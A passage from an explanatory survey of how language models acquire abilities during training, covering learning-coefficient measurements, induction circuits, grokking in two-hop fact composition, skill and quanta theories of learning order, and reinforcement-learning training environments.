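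The pattern recurs across model families, which makes it more interesting than a division found in one small model, but it is less clear that the boundaries between phases mark stages in the development of ability. The first phase coincides with the period when developers gradually raise the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, so the phase may end because of their schedule. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the contraction. Li and colleagues also saw signs of further expansions and contractions late in the training of OLMo-2 7B, so there may be more than three phases.

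A contraction also does not mean that the model has reduced its knowledge to a few main directions. Keeping only the ten directions with the most variation in OLMo-2 7B reduced accuracy on SciQ from 97 to about 16 percent, while removing only those ten barely changed it.

### Checking the geometry against a known circuit

If measurements like the LLC detect circuits, they should change when an independently identified circuit changes. Ji, Wang and Sun tested this on all 154 checkpoints of Pythia 1B in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). They chose bracket matching, where the model has to close the most recently opened bracket, as in "( [ ] )". They first identified a circuit for the task by intervening on the model's components, then compared it with the geometry of the loss around each of the 144 attention heads and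 perceptrons.

When a component's effect on the task changed between neighbouring checkpoints, the steepness of the loss around its weights tended to change too, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. Most of this moderate correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. The result also concerns steepness, which the LLC is supposed to ignore. An estimate closer to the LLC counts the directions in which the data constrain a component. It followed changes in causal effect across the components as a group, but not the growth of a circuit component that had already formed.

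Ji and colleagues also criticise the usual way of estimating the LLC in models this large. With standard settings, the noisy steps move each weight by several times its own size, so the sampled models make different predictions from the original. If the pull back to the starting weights is strong enough to prevent this, the estimate depends almost entirely on the pull rather than on the model. An LLC curve from a large model therefore needs an independent check before anyone uses it to identify stages. The criticism doesn't refute the results from the 3-million-parameter model, where the stages matched separate measurements of structure.

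### Changing the data to change the circuit

None of these correlations shows why a structure forms. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, ran a more direct test by changing the training data and predicting which structure would result. Their method starts by estimating how each part of the model would respond if a given piece of data counted slightly more. They collect these responses in a matrix χ, so that a small change Δh in the weights given to the data produces a structural change

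Δμ = χ Δh.

To aim for a particular structural change, they invert the relation and calculate the smallest change in the data that should produce it.

Wang and Murfet applied this to the 3-million-parameter architecture that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. One pattern in the matrix linked the induction circuit to tokens that continue a repeated sequence, such as the later parts of a rare biological term when it appears again. They then trained new models in which errors on these tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as normal, with four models for each setting. When the errors counted for nothing, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When they counted two or four times as much, the heads formed sooner and attended more strongly to the correct position. Models with normal weighting usually had one induction head, while those with fourfold weighting often had three.

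This is good evidence that the training signal on repeated sequences causes the circuit to form, and it favours the skill account. With the same architecture, the induction stage appears when predicting repetitions lowers the loss and almost disappears when it does not. Gao and Gao report a similar result for a small transformer they trained from scratch on their labelling task. The mechanism that keeps its readers from copying when no label has repeated developed only when training penalised copying in that situation.

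The stage account is compatible with the data causing a reorganisation, as long as the reorganisation helps the model with much more than the data that caused it. Wang and Murfet's experiment doesn't settle whether the induction circuit helps that broadly.

Their second experiment comes closer to testing whether the LLC itself matters. They trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, but left out every sequence that, like ")(", has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could then score perfectly on the training data either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Only the nesting rule rejects the omitted sequences, so they show which rule a model has learned. Models trained on the original data rejected 31 percent of them on average, and most had learned to compare the counts.

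When two solutions fit the data equally well, the Bayesian cost formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore added sequences that they expected to raise the LLC of the nesting rule, such as "(())))", which is correct except for two extra brackets at the end. The additions did raise it, and all 100 newly trained models learned to count. A second set of additions was meant to raise the LLC of the counting rule. These lowered the LLC of both rules instead, though more for nesting, and the average rejection rate rose to 50 percent.

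In both cases the models shifted towards the rule whose LLC had become relatively lower. This supports the theory, even though the second set worked in an unintended way, but it does not prove that the LLC caused the shift. Adding sequences also changes the errors that gradient descent corrects, which might make one rule easier to find for reasons unrelated to the LLC.

### From copying to reasoning

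Induction resembles multi-step reasoning in that the later head can work only after the earlier one has produced its result, so the model carries out two dependent steps in a single pass. Retrieval probably also matters when a model reasons in writing. To solve the apple problem, a model that has written "23 − 20 = 3" has to retrieve that 3 and the 6 from the question before it can add them.

But an induction head only raises the probability of a token already in the text. It can copy the 23 and the 20 but cannot produce the first 3. The reader heads that Gao and Gao found are more flexible because they can match related sentences that are worded differently, but they also end by copying a label from the prompt. Bracket matching is closer to reasoning, since the model must track something that changes with every token. TriviaQA mainly tests factual knowledge.

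The timing also counts against any simple link between the induction stage and general ability. Pythia 1B had its induction heads after 6 billion tokens. Its bracket matching improved only gradually, and after 300 billion tokens it still gave the right closing bracket at just under 60 percent of the positions that Ji and colleagues scored. That figure somewhat understates the model's ability, because most of its errors were opening brackets, which are often legal at those positions too. When Ji and colleagues compared only the closing brackets, the model ranked the right one first 86 percent of the time. Even so, bracket matching did not arrive with the induction heads, so copying may be necessary for much of what comes later but not enough to produce it.

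The pretraining evidence therefore supports real transitions in particular mechanisms, but its support for a stage of reasoning is much weaker. A stronger test would apply Wang and Murfet's reweighting to a model large enough to solve word problems, date questions and logic puzzles. If the model learned none of these without induction heads, even when the wording gave it little to copy, induction heads would look like part of a shared foundation for reasoning. If it failed only on problems that require retrieving something from the text, induction would look more like one skill that many tasks use.

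## Small models trained from scratch to reason

When a model trained on web text answers a reasoning question, it is hard to rule out that the answer was in that text. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing a small world of facts and training a new model on nothing else, so they know every fact and question it has seen. These experiments are the strongest evidence so far that reasoning itself, and not only copying, can develop in stages.

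### Why storing the facts is not enough

Most of these experiments use two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. For example, the training data might include the facts that Ana's teacher is Ben and that Ben lives in Cork, and the model is then asked where Ana's teacher lives. It receives the question as three symbols (Ana, teacher, city) and has to answer in a single pass, without writing anything down first. Researchers call Ben, who isn't named in the question, the bridge entity.

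A model could store both facts perfectly and still fail to answer the two-hop question, because each layer of a transformer has its own weights. If the lower layers store Ben's city, the model can answer "Where does Ben live?". But in the two-hop question, the lower layers must first identify Ben, so the upper layers need their own copy of the fact about his city. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. After fine-tuning, a model could answer 97 percent of single-fact questions but only about 1 percent of two-hop questions.

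Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* that longer training can overcome the problem. They generated 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts. They also trained it on two-hop questions and answers built from 95 percent of the facts (the linked facts). The other 5 percent (the isolated facts) appeared in the training data only on their own.

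After about 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99 percent of its training examples right, but it had never scored above 9.2 percent on unseen questions about linked facts. It approached perfect accuracy on those questions only after about 50 times as many steps. When a model starts doing well on unseen cases long after it has learned the training cases, this is called grokking.

### Why the model switches circuits

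To see what changed, Wang and colleagues intervened on the model at successive checkpoints. They replaced the vector that a middle layer had computed at "teacher" with the one from the same question about a different relation, and checked whether the prediction changed. The vector had very little influence on the answer at the start of grokking, but its influence then grew steadily.

They concluded that the model had first learned a memorising circuit, which links each whole question directly to its answer. A generalising circuit, in which the lower layers find Ben and the upper layers find his city, gradually took over. The middle layer already contained a strong signal for the bridge entity before grokking, so the second lookup was the main part that formed later.

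Both circuits fit the training data, but they need different amounts of storage. With 7.2 training questions per linked fact, the memorising circuit must store 40,000 facts and 273,600 separate answers. The generalising circuit needs at most two copies of the facts, or 80,000 items.

Weight decay, a standard training rule, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it back up. Once both circuits predict the training answers well, weight decay therefore favours the one that can do so with less total weight. Wang and colleagues confirmed that stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner and weaker weight decay delayed it.

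The delay also depends on the data. With 18 questions per linked fact, the model reached 96.7 percent accuracy on unseen questions before it had finished fitting the training set, so there was hardly a separate memorising stage. Adding entities while keeping the ratio of questions to linked facts fixed didn't change the relative delay.

Counting stored facts is a crude measure of complexity. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses the LLC instead. In this account, training can reach several regions of weights (basins) where the loss is almost zero, and grokking is a move from a complex basin to a simpler one. When the losses are equal, the Bayesian formula from the previous section favours the solution with the lower LLC.

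Researchers trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. The networks reached near-perfect accuracy on the training sums almost at once. The average local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of model complexity, rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply. The researchers estimated the LLC from the training sums alone, so they measured this internal change separately from the accuracy it is supposed to explain.

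The evidence that the generalising solution is simpler comes from the measured curves, and the theory behind it is less secure. Taken at face value, the formulas that Cullen and colleagues derive put the two solutions in the wrong order. For a network of the size they used, the formulas give an LLC of about 80,900 for the late, generalising solution and at most about 27,100 for the memorising one. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen. Cullen and colleagues also warn that a trained network can have a lower LLC than their late-stage formula predicts.

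The formulas for these two solutions also apply only to shallow networks that square their inputs, and the theory covers which solution is preferable, not when gradient descent will find it. Gradient descent may never find it. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports a single run in which a model with 10.63 million parameters trained on arithmetic for 1.5 million steps and still got none of 40 unseen cases right.

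### Three stages of two-hop reasoning

In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to find out which training data each improvement requires. They kept the 2,000 entities, 200 kinds of relation and 40,000 facts, and trained for up to three weeks. They tested the model on 3,000 unseen questions of each of four kinds, which differed in whether the first and second facts were each linked or isolated.

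| Stage | What the model can answer | Training data needed | Internal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Memorisation | Training facts and questions | Those facts and questions | Vectors for the same bridge entity are scattered |
| 2. Generalisation to linked facts | Unseen questions made of two linked facts | Two-hop questions that use the second fact in second position | Vectors from linked facts converge |
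| 3. Generalisation to isolated first facts | Unseen questions with an isolated fact first and a linked fact second | Also both kinds of fact on their own, with linked facts in a large majority | Vectors from isolated facts join them |

The model never learned to answer questions in which the second fact was isolated.

Surprisingly, a model trained only on two-hop questions, with no single facts, still reached stage 2, though much later. Stage 2 also required practice with each fact in the right position. When Ye and colleagues kept certain facts out of second position in every training question, the model failed on unseen questions that needed them there, even if it had used the same facts in first position. Facts that appeared more often in second position also became usable earlier. These results favour the skill account, because the smooth accuracy curve of stage 2 is partly an average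 over many facts that become usable at different times, depending on the data.

Stage 3 appeared when linked facts made up 95 or 80 percent of the total, but not at 50 or 30 percent. It also did not appear when the model saw the linked facts only inside two-hop questions and never as single facts.

The internal measurements help to explain this. In one test, Ye and colleagues took the vector computed after "Ana, teacher" and inserted it at the same place in a different question, such as one about the employer of Dan's sister. If the vector works as a representation of Ana's teacher, Ben, the model should name Ben's employer. It almost never did in stage 1, but it did in the later stages, mainly with vectors from the middle layers.

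In stage 1, the researchers could already read the bridge entity from the vector for 92 percent of linked facts, but the vector was not yet consistent across different routes to the same entity. Two routes to Ben, such as Ana's teacher and Dan's brother, at first produced vectors pointing in different directions. These vectors converged during stage 2 for linked facts and during stage 3 for isolated facts.

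The same pattern appeared with three hops, where the model could handle an isolated fact only in first position. A model with 1.5 billion parameters also reached all three stages on the two-hop data, though its stage 3 was unstable. In that model, the vectors from linked facts converged well before accuracy rose, so consistent vectors are not enough for accurate answers without the second lookup.

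### A new way of reasoning, or a wider use of one circuit?

Ye and colleagues call the success of stage 3 "illusory". A transformer computes the same vector after "Ana, teacher" whether or not "city" follows, so training on single facts also shapes the vectors the model uses to answer two-hop questions. This overlap helps with isolated facts only when they come first in the question. The order of stages 2 and 3 is not strong evidence of development either, because in stage 3 the model uses the second lookup it learned in stage 2.

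Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, reproduced this order and explained why isolated facts fail in second position. When the model answers "Ben, city", its lower layers already produce "Cork" and the upper layers only pass it on, so training on that fact never teaches the upper layers to get from Ben to Cork. When the lower and upper halves of the model shared weights, it learned to answer all four kinds of question. The limit that remained after stage 3 therefore came from the architecture, and more training would probably not have removed it.

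He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) most directly challenge the idea of a new stage of reasoning in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*. Their model, which also had shared weights, normally needed about a million steps to answer questions about isolated facts reliably. When they added training questions that used those facts in both positions, the model reached the same internal route within 300,000 steps. They argue that the route forms early for linked facts, and that the long grokking phase only extends it to the remaining facts.

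In another run, they added the isolated facts only in second position. Accuracy on unseen questions again rose late, but the correct bridge entity did not appear in the middle layers. A grokking curve therefore does not prove that the expected circuit has formed.

He and colleagues then taught their models 2,000 new facts. A model with the real circuit could quickly use a new fact in first position, but needed much more data or another long phase of training to use one in second position. If it had learned a general rule for combining facts, it should have managed both.

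These results are evidence of a real transition in how a model answers two-hop questions, but by the tests set out earlier, it is a transition within one domain. None of these experiments checked whether the same change helps with subtraction or a logic puzzle, and the models had no training that would let them attempt either.

### Closed worlds and large models

One objection is that the stages come from how researchers train these models. In the main run by Wang and colleagues, one pass through the data took about 600 steps, so the model had trained on each example more than 20 times by the time it finished memorising, and over a thousand times by the time it generalised. Pretraining usually makes about one pass through its text, so most of the text is new to the model, and a low loss on it requires some generalisation.

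Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for the pattern in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. They reported "local" grokking rather than one transition affecting most data at once. The loss on a group of training texts settled, and accuracy on related benchmark questions rose after a delay that differed between groups. After the loss had settled, the model also began to route different texts through more similar sets of experts.

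This evidence is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and consistently. Accuracy on such a group has to rise around that point, so the grouping creates part of the jump. They also matched questions to training texts by similarity, which doesn't show that learning those texts caused the later improvement. And if different groups generalise at different times, the result fits the skill account better than the idea of a general stage of reasoning.

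Another concern is whether the training data resembles real text. Ye and colleagues defend their high share of linked facts as realistic, because most things in real text appear in many connections. But Pan and colleagues describe research by Abramov and others, which found that natural text often has too few combined facts to trigger grokking and that synthetic examples could make up the shortage. Karmim and colleagues also report a discouraging result. Adding two-hop text about some of the invented people raised accuracy on new questions about those people to as much as 76 percent, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1 or 2 percent. However, this experiment tested only the hardest case, in which both facts needed for an answer were isolated, because the people without two-hop text were connected only to one another.

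The training objective may matter too. Many controlled experiments train the model to predict only the answer. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models to predict every token, as in pretraining. They then tested the models on questions whose bridge entity had not appeared in any two-hop training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them. A looped design improved for a while and then got worse, although it could still recall both facts.

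Models can struggle to combine facts even when the prompt supplies them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of general text. The models read three birth years, three statements about who was born in the same year as whom, and a question. None reliably beat the one-in-three accuracy of guessing. Much stronger models exist, and models that write out the intermediate step can avoid much of the problem. But the result suggests that training on general text produces the two-hop transition less readily than training on a small closed world.

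Answering the objection convincingly would require training a large model in the usual way, with invented facts scattered through its pretraining text. Researchers would have to control how often each fact appeared and keep Ana and Cork from ever appearing together, since the model could otherwise learn a direct association. They would then test closely spaced checkpoints. On the stage account, single facts should become reliable first. Accuracy on two-hop questions about many unrelated subjects should then rise over the same limited period, as swapping the bridge vector begins to change the answers in the expected way. The same internal change should help with other problems that depend on an intermediate result, such as finding the date of a postponed concert. If each relation instead improves on its own schedule, according to how often the text combines it with others, large models are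 learning two-hop reasoning as a collection of skills.

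## What counts as a skill, and the order in which skills are learned

Calling two-hop reasoning a collection of skills assumes that researchers can tell skills apart and count them, which is hard. To add 606 and 879, for example, a model has to produce four digits and carry a 1 twice. A researcher could count addition as one skill, count each digit position separately, or treat carrying as a skill that several positions share. They could also define skills more broadly, as "arithmetic", or more narrowly, as "6 + 9".

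A skill is the ability to perform one specified operation or kind of task. Researchers choose how broadly to define that task, and their choice affects whether learning looks sudden or gradual. A model might learn "6 + 9" in a moment, but if the skill is "arithmetic", the same training run shows slow improvement as the model learns one sum after another. If "solving problems in several steps" counts as a single skill, the skill account becomes hard to distinguish from the stage account.

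### Skills defined by training data

A skill can be defined precisely by the text that teaches it. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) call a unit of behaviour a skill if it has an associated set of texts such that training a model on some of them improves its average performance on the rest. Researchers can test whether a behaviour meets this definition, but the definition doesn't fix how broad a skill should be. The examples range from writing Spanish questions about certain Wikipedia articles to predicting the text of tax court rulings.

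The relations between skills are more informative. Chen and colleagues draw an arrow from skill A to skill B if a model trained on an equal mix of A and B needs no more data in total to learn B than a model trained only on B. Since half of the mix is A, an arrow means examples of A are at least as useful for learning B as the examples of B they replace.

The share of possible arrows that appear is a partial test of whether someone has divided the data sensibly. If they divide it at random, training on any part helps a model learn every other part, so all the possible arrows appear. If they divide it too finely, training on one part may not help with any other. Chen and colleagues found 97 percent of the possible arrows when they divided one set of instructions by type, 4 percent when they divided a collection of legal texts by source, and 43 percent when they divided a large set of language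 tasks by category. They consider only the last a useful set of skills. The test can rule out a bad division, but more than one division might pass it.

In one experiment, a model with 125 million parameters solved puzzles such as "r = 1, y = not r, b = not y", where each letter's value depends on the one before. It learned to find the third letter's value in 36 percent fewer training steps when it trained on the first three letters equally than when it trained only on the third. We would expect this if learning to find the earlier values is a prerequisite for learning to find the third.

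In three-digit addition, the model learned the ones digit in 32 percent fewer steps when it also trained on the tens digit, even though the ones digit can be worked out without it. An arrow therefore shows that one skill helps a model learn another, not that the second logically contains the first.

### Skills as indivisible units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose instead that skills have a natural smallest size. On their quanta hypothesis, everything a model learns comes in indivisible units called quanta, such as a fact or a simple algorithm, and a model either has a quantum or lacks it. Models learn the quanta that lower the loss most first. Text also calls on some quanta much more often than others, with the frequency of the kth most common one following a power law:

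pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1).

After a model has learned n quanta, its remaining avoidable loss depends on the total frequency of the quanta it hasn't learned. This total is roughly proportional to n^−α, so the loss falls smoothly even though the model learns each quantum all at once.

Suppose predicting each token requires one of 1,000 skills, and the kth most common skill is needed 1/k as often as the most common. Until the model learns a skill, its loss is higher by 1 on every token that requires it. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency and the model learns the most common skill at step 100, it learns the tenth most common at step 1,000 and the hundredth at step 10,000.

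| Training step | Skills the model has | Average avoidable loss | Drop from the next skill |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.134 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.866 | 0.067 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.609 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.307 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.000 | – |

Every gain here is as abrupt as possible, but only the first few would be visible on a graph of the average loss. After that, the curve would look smooth. The skill account also predicts that if the hundredth skill in this example were twice as common in the data, the model would learn it at about step 5,000.

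Michaud and colleagues confirmed that a network can learn this way. They trained small networks on 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, usually earlier for the more common subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly.

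The evidence from language models is weaker. In Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on a few tokens dropped at one particular size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta. This might be true, but a smooth curve could come from many small jumps or from gradual improvement without quanta, so it can neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is discrete, and that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

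They also tried to find quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, and grouped the tokens that would push the model's weights in similar directions during training. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. But the researchers had no principled way to choose the number of groups and tried many values, so even this method doesn't settle how finely to divide skills.

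The hypothesis also treats quanta as independent, so only frequency sets the order in which they are learned. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the quanta model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. It compares this model with a "Domino" model, which implies that the number of learned skills grows in proportion to training time. The Domino model seems to fit published results somewhat better, though the paper does not claim that it fully describes them. If it is more accurate, a skill's frequency still affects its place in the order, but not by the simple rule in the example.

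### Breakthroughs under a smooth curve

If a smooth average masks many abrupt gains, researchers should be able to find them by breaking the average into its parts. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) did this in two ways in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, using a model that learned to add three-digit numbers.

They first tracked the loss on each example separately and grouped examples whose losses changed at similar times. The groups matched the positions of the digits. But an example can depend on several skills, and a change in one can mask a gain in another. Suppose that between two checkpoints, moving the weights in one direction lowers an example's loss by 0.30, while moving them in another direction raises it by 0.28. The example's total loss then falls by only 0.02.

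To separate such effects, Kangaslahti and colleagues selected the directions in weight space in which the loss curved most steeply at successive checkpoints. For each example and direction, they multiplied the slope of the loss by the distance the weights had moved along that direction, then added a correction for curvature. Summing these values over training gives a separate loss curve for each direction. When they grouped examples by these curves, they found the digit positions again, and also carrying, which they had not found using the ordinary loss curves. They also report interpretable groups in English text.

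This is good evidence that a model can learn distinct things while its loss curve stays smooth. It is weaker evidence that the model learned each of them abruptly. The formula dates a breakthrough to the moment when a curve's rate of change shifts most, and every curve has such a moment, even one that changes slowly throughout. A different choice of directions might also divide the same training run into different skills.

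### How skills combine

Solving the apple problem takes several skills at once, and so does understanding most ordinary text. Arora and Goyal (2023) start from this fact in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. In one example, councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Working out who "they" refers to requires grammar, an understanding of causes, and knowledge of how councils and demonstrations work.

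Arora and Goyal's theory assumes that each passage requires a random set of k skills. A model's competence at a skill is how often it correctly answers comprehension questions about passages that require that skill. Competence is therefore a matter of degree, whereas a model either has or lacks a quantum. Arora and Goyal never specify what the skills are. Their proof works for any list, as long as passages mix the skills at random and there are many more passages than skills.

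Suppose a model makes a mistake on 10 percent of passages. If we join the passages into random pairs, it makes a mistake in about 20 percent of the pairs. A better model that fails on 5 percent of single passages fails on about 10 percent of the pairs. In their main result, Arora and Goyal prove that the better model's guaranteed competence at pairs of skills then matches the first model's guaranteed competence at single skills.

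Making the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable loss. So if a model is reasonably good at single skills, a model ten times larger should be about as good at pairs, one a hundred times larger at groups of four, and one a thousand times larger at groups of eight. With 10,000 skills there are about 10³² ways to choose eight in order, far more than any training text could contain. A model that is good at groups of eight must therefore handle many combinations it did not see in training.

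A lower loss raises a model's competence at most skills and combinations of skills at once, so the model wouldn't need separate training on every combination. This makes the skill account more plausible as an explanation of reasoning, and explains how many tasks can improve together without a new shared internal mechanism.

But the theory assumes that larger models have a lower loss and doesn't explain how a model combines anything. In the experiments with invented facts, small models that knew nearly every fact could combine almost none of them. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof covers only text like the training text, and the experiments kept certain facts out of every combination. But it does show that the theory depends heavily on the assumption of random mixing.

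Combining skills could also produce a sudden jump. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) treats the skills at each level of difficulty as points with random links between them, and the links determine which skills a model can combine. If each point has c links on average, the share γ of points in the largest connected group satisfies

γ = 1 − e^(−cγ).

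This share is practically zero with one link per point or fewer, 58 percent with 1.5 links, and 80 percent with two. Links that accumulate steadily can therefore make many combinations possible over a short period. If a task requires skills from several levels, its accuracy is a weighted average of several such curves and rises more smoothly.

The three main treatments differ in what they count as a skill and in what determines the order of learning.

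| Treatment | What a skill is | How a model has it | What affects the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | An indivisible unit inside the model | Fully or not at all | How often text calls on it |
| Arora and Goyal | Something a passage requires, left unspecified | To some degree | Its frequency, and how many skills must combine |
| Chen and colleagues | Behaviour that a set of texts improves | To some degree, with a chosen loss as the pass mark | Which other skills help the model learn it |

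### A similar order in different models

Liu and colleagues tested whether real models learn skills in the same order. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis is that, during pretraining, different models learn tasks in much the same order, and learn simple tasks no later than the tasks built from them. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. They combined some of these into 38 composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards.

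They gave these tasks to checkpoints of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each model's accuracy on each task first passed 80 percent. They compared the order of the tasks in each pair of models, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, followed by tasks such as capitalizing letters, then changing the forms of words, then translation. Harder and composite tasks mostly came last.

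Liu and colleagues say they studied nine models, but they report 45 pairs of models, and nine models make only 36. The other nine pairs come from a tenth model, Pythia 2.8B, which appears in their table of correlations. They also repeated the analysis with nine models and several definitions of when a model has learned a task.

| When a model counts as having learned a task | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
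|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy reaches 50 percent | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy reaches 80 percent and stays there for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy reaches half of the model's own best | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy reaches 80 percent of the model's own best | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The agreement is therefore strong only with a fixed pass mark. Liu and colleagues suggest a reasonable explanation. If a weak model never gets above 10 percent on a task, it reaches half of its best score at 5 percent, when it can't really do the task. A fixed mark avoids this problem but makes the order partly a ranking of difficulty. If a model starts improving at two tasks on the same day but improves twice as fast at one of them, it will pass 80 percent on that task first. Tasks that a model never learned also share last place, so tasks too hard for every model could raise the correlation.

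Models learned the composite task no earlier than either of its parts in 54 of 76 cases, or 71 percent. They learned it before one of its parts in 19 cases and before both in three. Liu and colleagues don't explain how 38 composite tasks produced 76 cases.

The three strongest exceptions all involve finding a first letter. The sample question for the simple version gives a whole sentence, while a sample for one of the composites gives a single word, so the simple version may be harder than it looks. Or the model may have learned the composite directly, without chaining the steps as the researchers did. Either way, the researchers' division of composites into parts doesn't always match the way models learn.

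Liu and colleagues also predicted how a model's accuracy on a composite task would change during training. For each task, they averaged the model's internal vectors at the end of prompts it had answered correctly. They then predicted a left-out task's accuracy curve by combining the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks whose vectors were similar to its own. The predictions explained 68 to 84 percent of the variation (R²) on average, depending on the model.

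This links internal measurements to the timing of learning, but it is less impressive as a forecast. The method needs prompts that the model has already answered correctly, so it can't predict an ability that no checkpoint has yet shown. The R² is a squared correlation, so it measures how well the predicted curve matches the shape of the true one, regardless of height. For the smallest model, the predictions missed the true accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. The simple tasks alone were not enough to predict the composites well. Excluding the other composite tasks raised the average error in every model, by 13.5 points overall.

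The checkpoints are also too far apart to show much about whether models learned these tasks abruptly. Liu and colleagues took about 20 from each model, within its first trillion tokens, and report a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens. For a model trained on the full trillion, 20 evenly spaced checkpoints would be 50 billion tokens apart. With either spacing, if accuracy rose from 10 to 90 percent between two checkpoints, nobody could tell whether the rise took one billion tokens or nearly the whole gap. Pythia 1B formed its induction heads within its first 6 billion tokens, so a change like that could begin and end between two checkpoints.

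Small tests also add noise. The basic arithmetic test has only ten questions, so one answer moves the score by 10 points and could change when the model passes.

### Why a common order fits both accounts

Models first copy, then change the forms of words, then translate, and later solve problems in several steps. This common order looks like a series of stages, but the quanta model produces a common order without stages, as long as different training texts require the skills with similar frequencies. Composite tasks would tend to come late anyway because they depend on simpler skills, as multiplication depends on addition.

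The agreement between models with different training data is more interesting. The correlation is 0.87 between Amber, which was trained mainly on natural language, and Crystal, whose data had much more code. Frequency alone couldn't explain a shared order if the two datasets differed greatly in how often each skill appeared. But Liu and colleagues didn't measure those frequencies, and both datasets probably contained a great deal of copying and far fewer words spelled backwards. The order would also be the same in both models if it depended only on the difficulty of the tasks.

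The accounts predict different results when a developer deliberately changes how often a skill appears in the training data. Suppose models normally learn two-step arithmetic after 400 billion tokens, and a developer makes examples of it four times as common. On the simplest version of the quanta model, models should learn it after about 100 billion tokens, and the timing of other skills should hardly change. On the stage account, the extra examples might not help until a broader reorganisation happens, or they might bring that reorganisation forward, in which case models would also improve at logic puzzles sooner.

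Chen and colleagues did change the training data, and their results fit the skill account better. Training on one category of language task helped with some others but not with most, which suggests that the tasks rely on groups of related skills rather than a single ability. However, they measured loss on fairly ordinary language tasks, so the result may not hold for multi-step reasoning.

Training on one narrow skill can change how a model works internally. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* trained an 86-million-parameter model from scratch on worked arithmetic exercises in Indonesian, using only next-token prediction. The model went through three distinct phases of learning. It first learned to follow the written procedure, and later began to retrieve intermediate results without working through the steps. Because all the exercises were arithmetic, these phases are not evidence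 that the model became better at reasoning about anything else, even though both its internal workings and its behavior appeared to develop.

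## Training specific skills directly and how far they transfer

Developers also train particular skills on purpose. A developer who wants a model to use spreadsheets can build an imitation spreadsheet program, write several hundred tasks for it, and reward the model each time a checker confirms that it completed one. Measuring how far the gains spread beyond spreadsheets is a good test of the two accounts.

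### How a developer builds in a skill

For Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people who make such training materials or work at companies that train models. The main product is an environment, which defines what actions a model can take and what each one does. In the spreadsheet example, the environment is the imitation program. Each task adds an instruction, such as making a pivot table of revenue by region, and a grader that compares the result with a reference solution. The training is usually a form of RLVR in which the model acts on a program instead of only writing an answer, although some graders are language models that apply a written rubric.

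The tasks have to be of the right difficulty. Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt with reward r gets the score

A = (r − m) / s,

where m is the average reward of the group of attempts and s is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive scores more probable and attempts with negative scores less probable. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, it scores 7.9 and each failure scores −0.13. If all 64 fail, or all succeed, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model already solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. One suggested also including some that it never solves, since they may come within reach as it improves on easier ones.

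The first environments were for mathematics and coding, and office work is now a major area of growth. Developers can buy imitations of Slack, Airbnb or a Bloomberg terminal. Interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product can cost around $300,000. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

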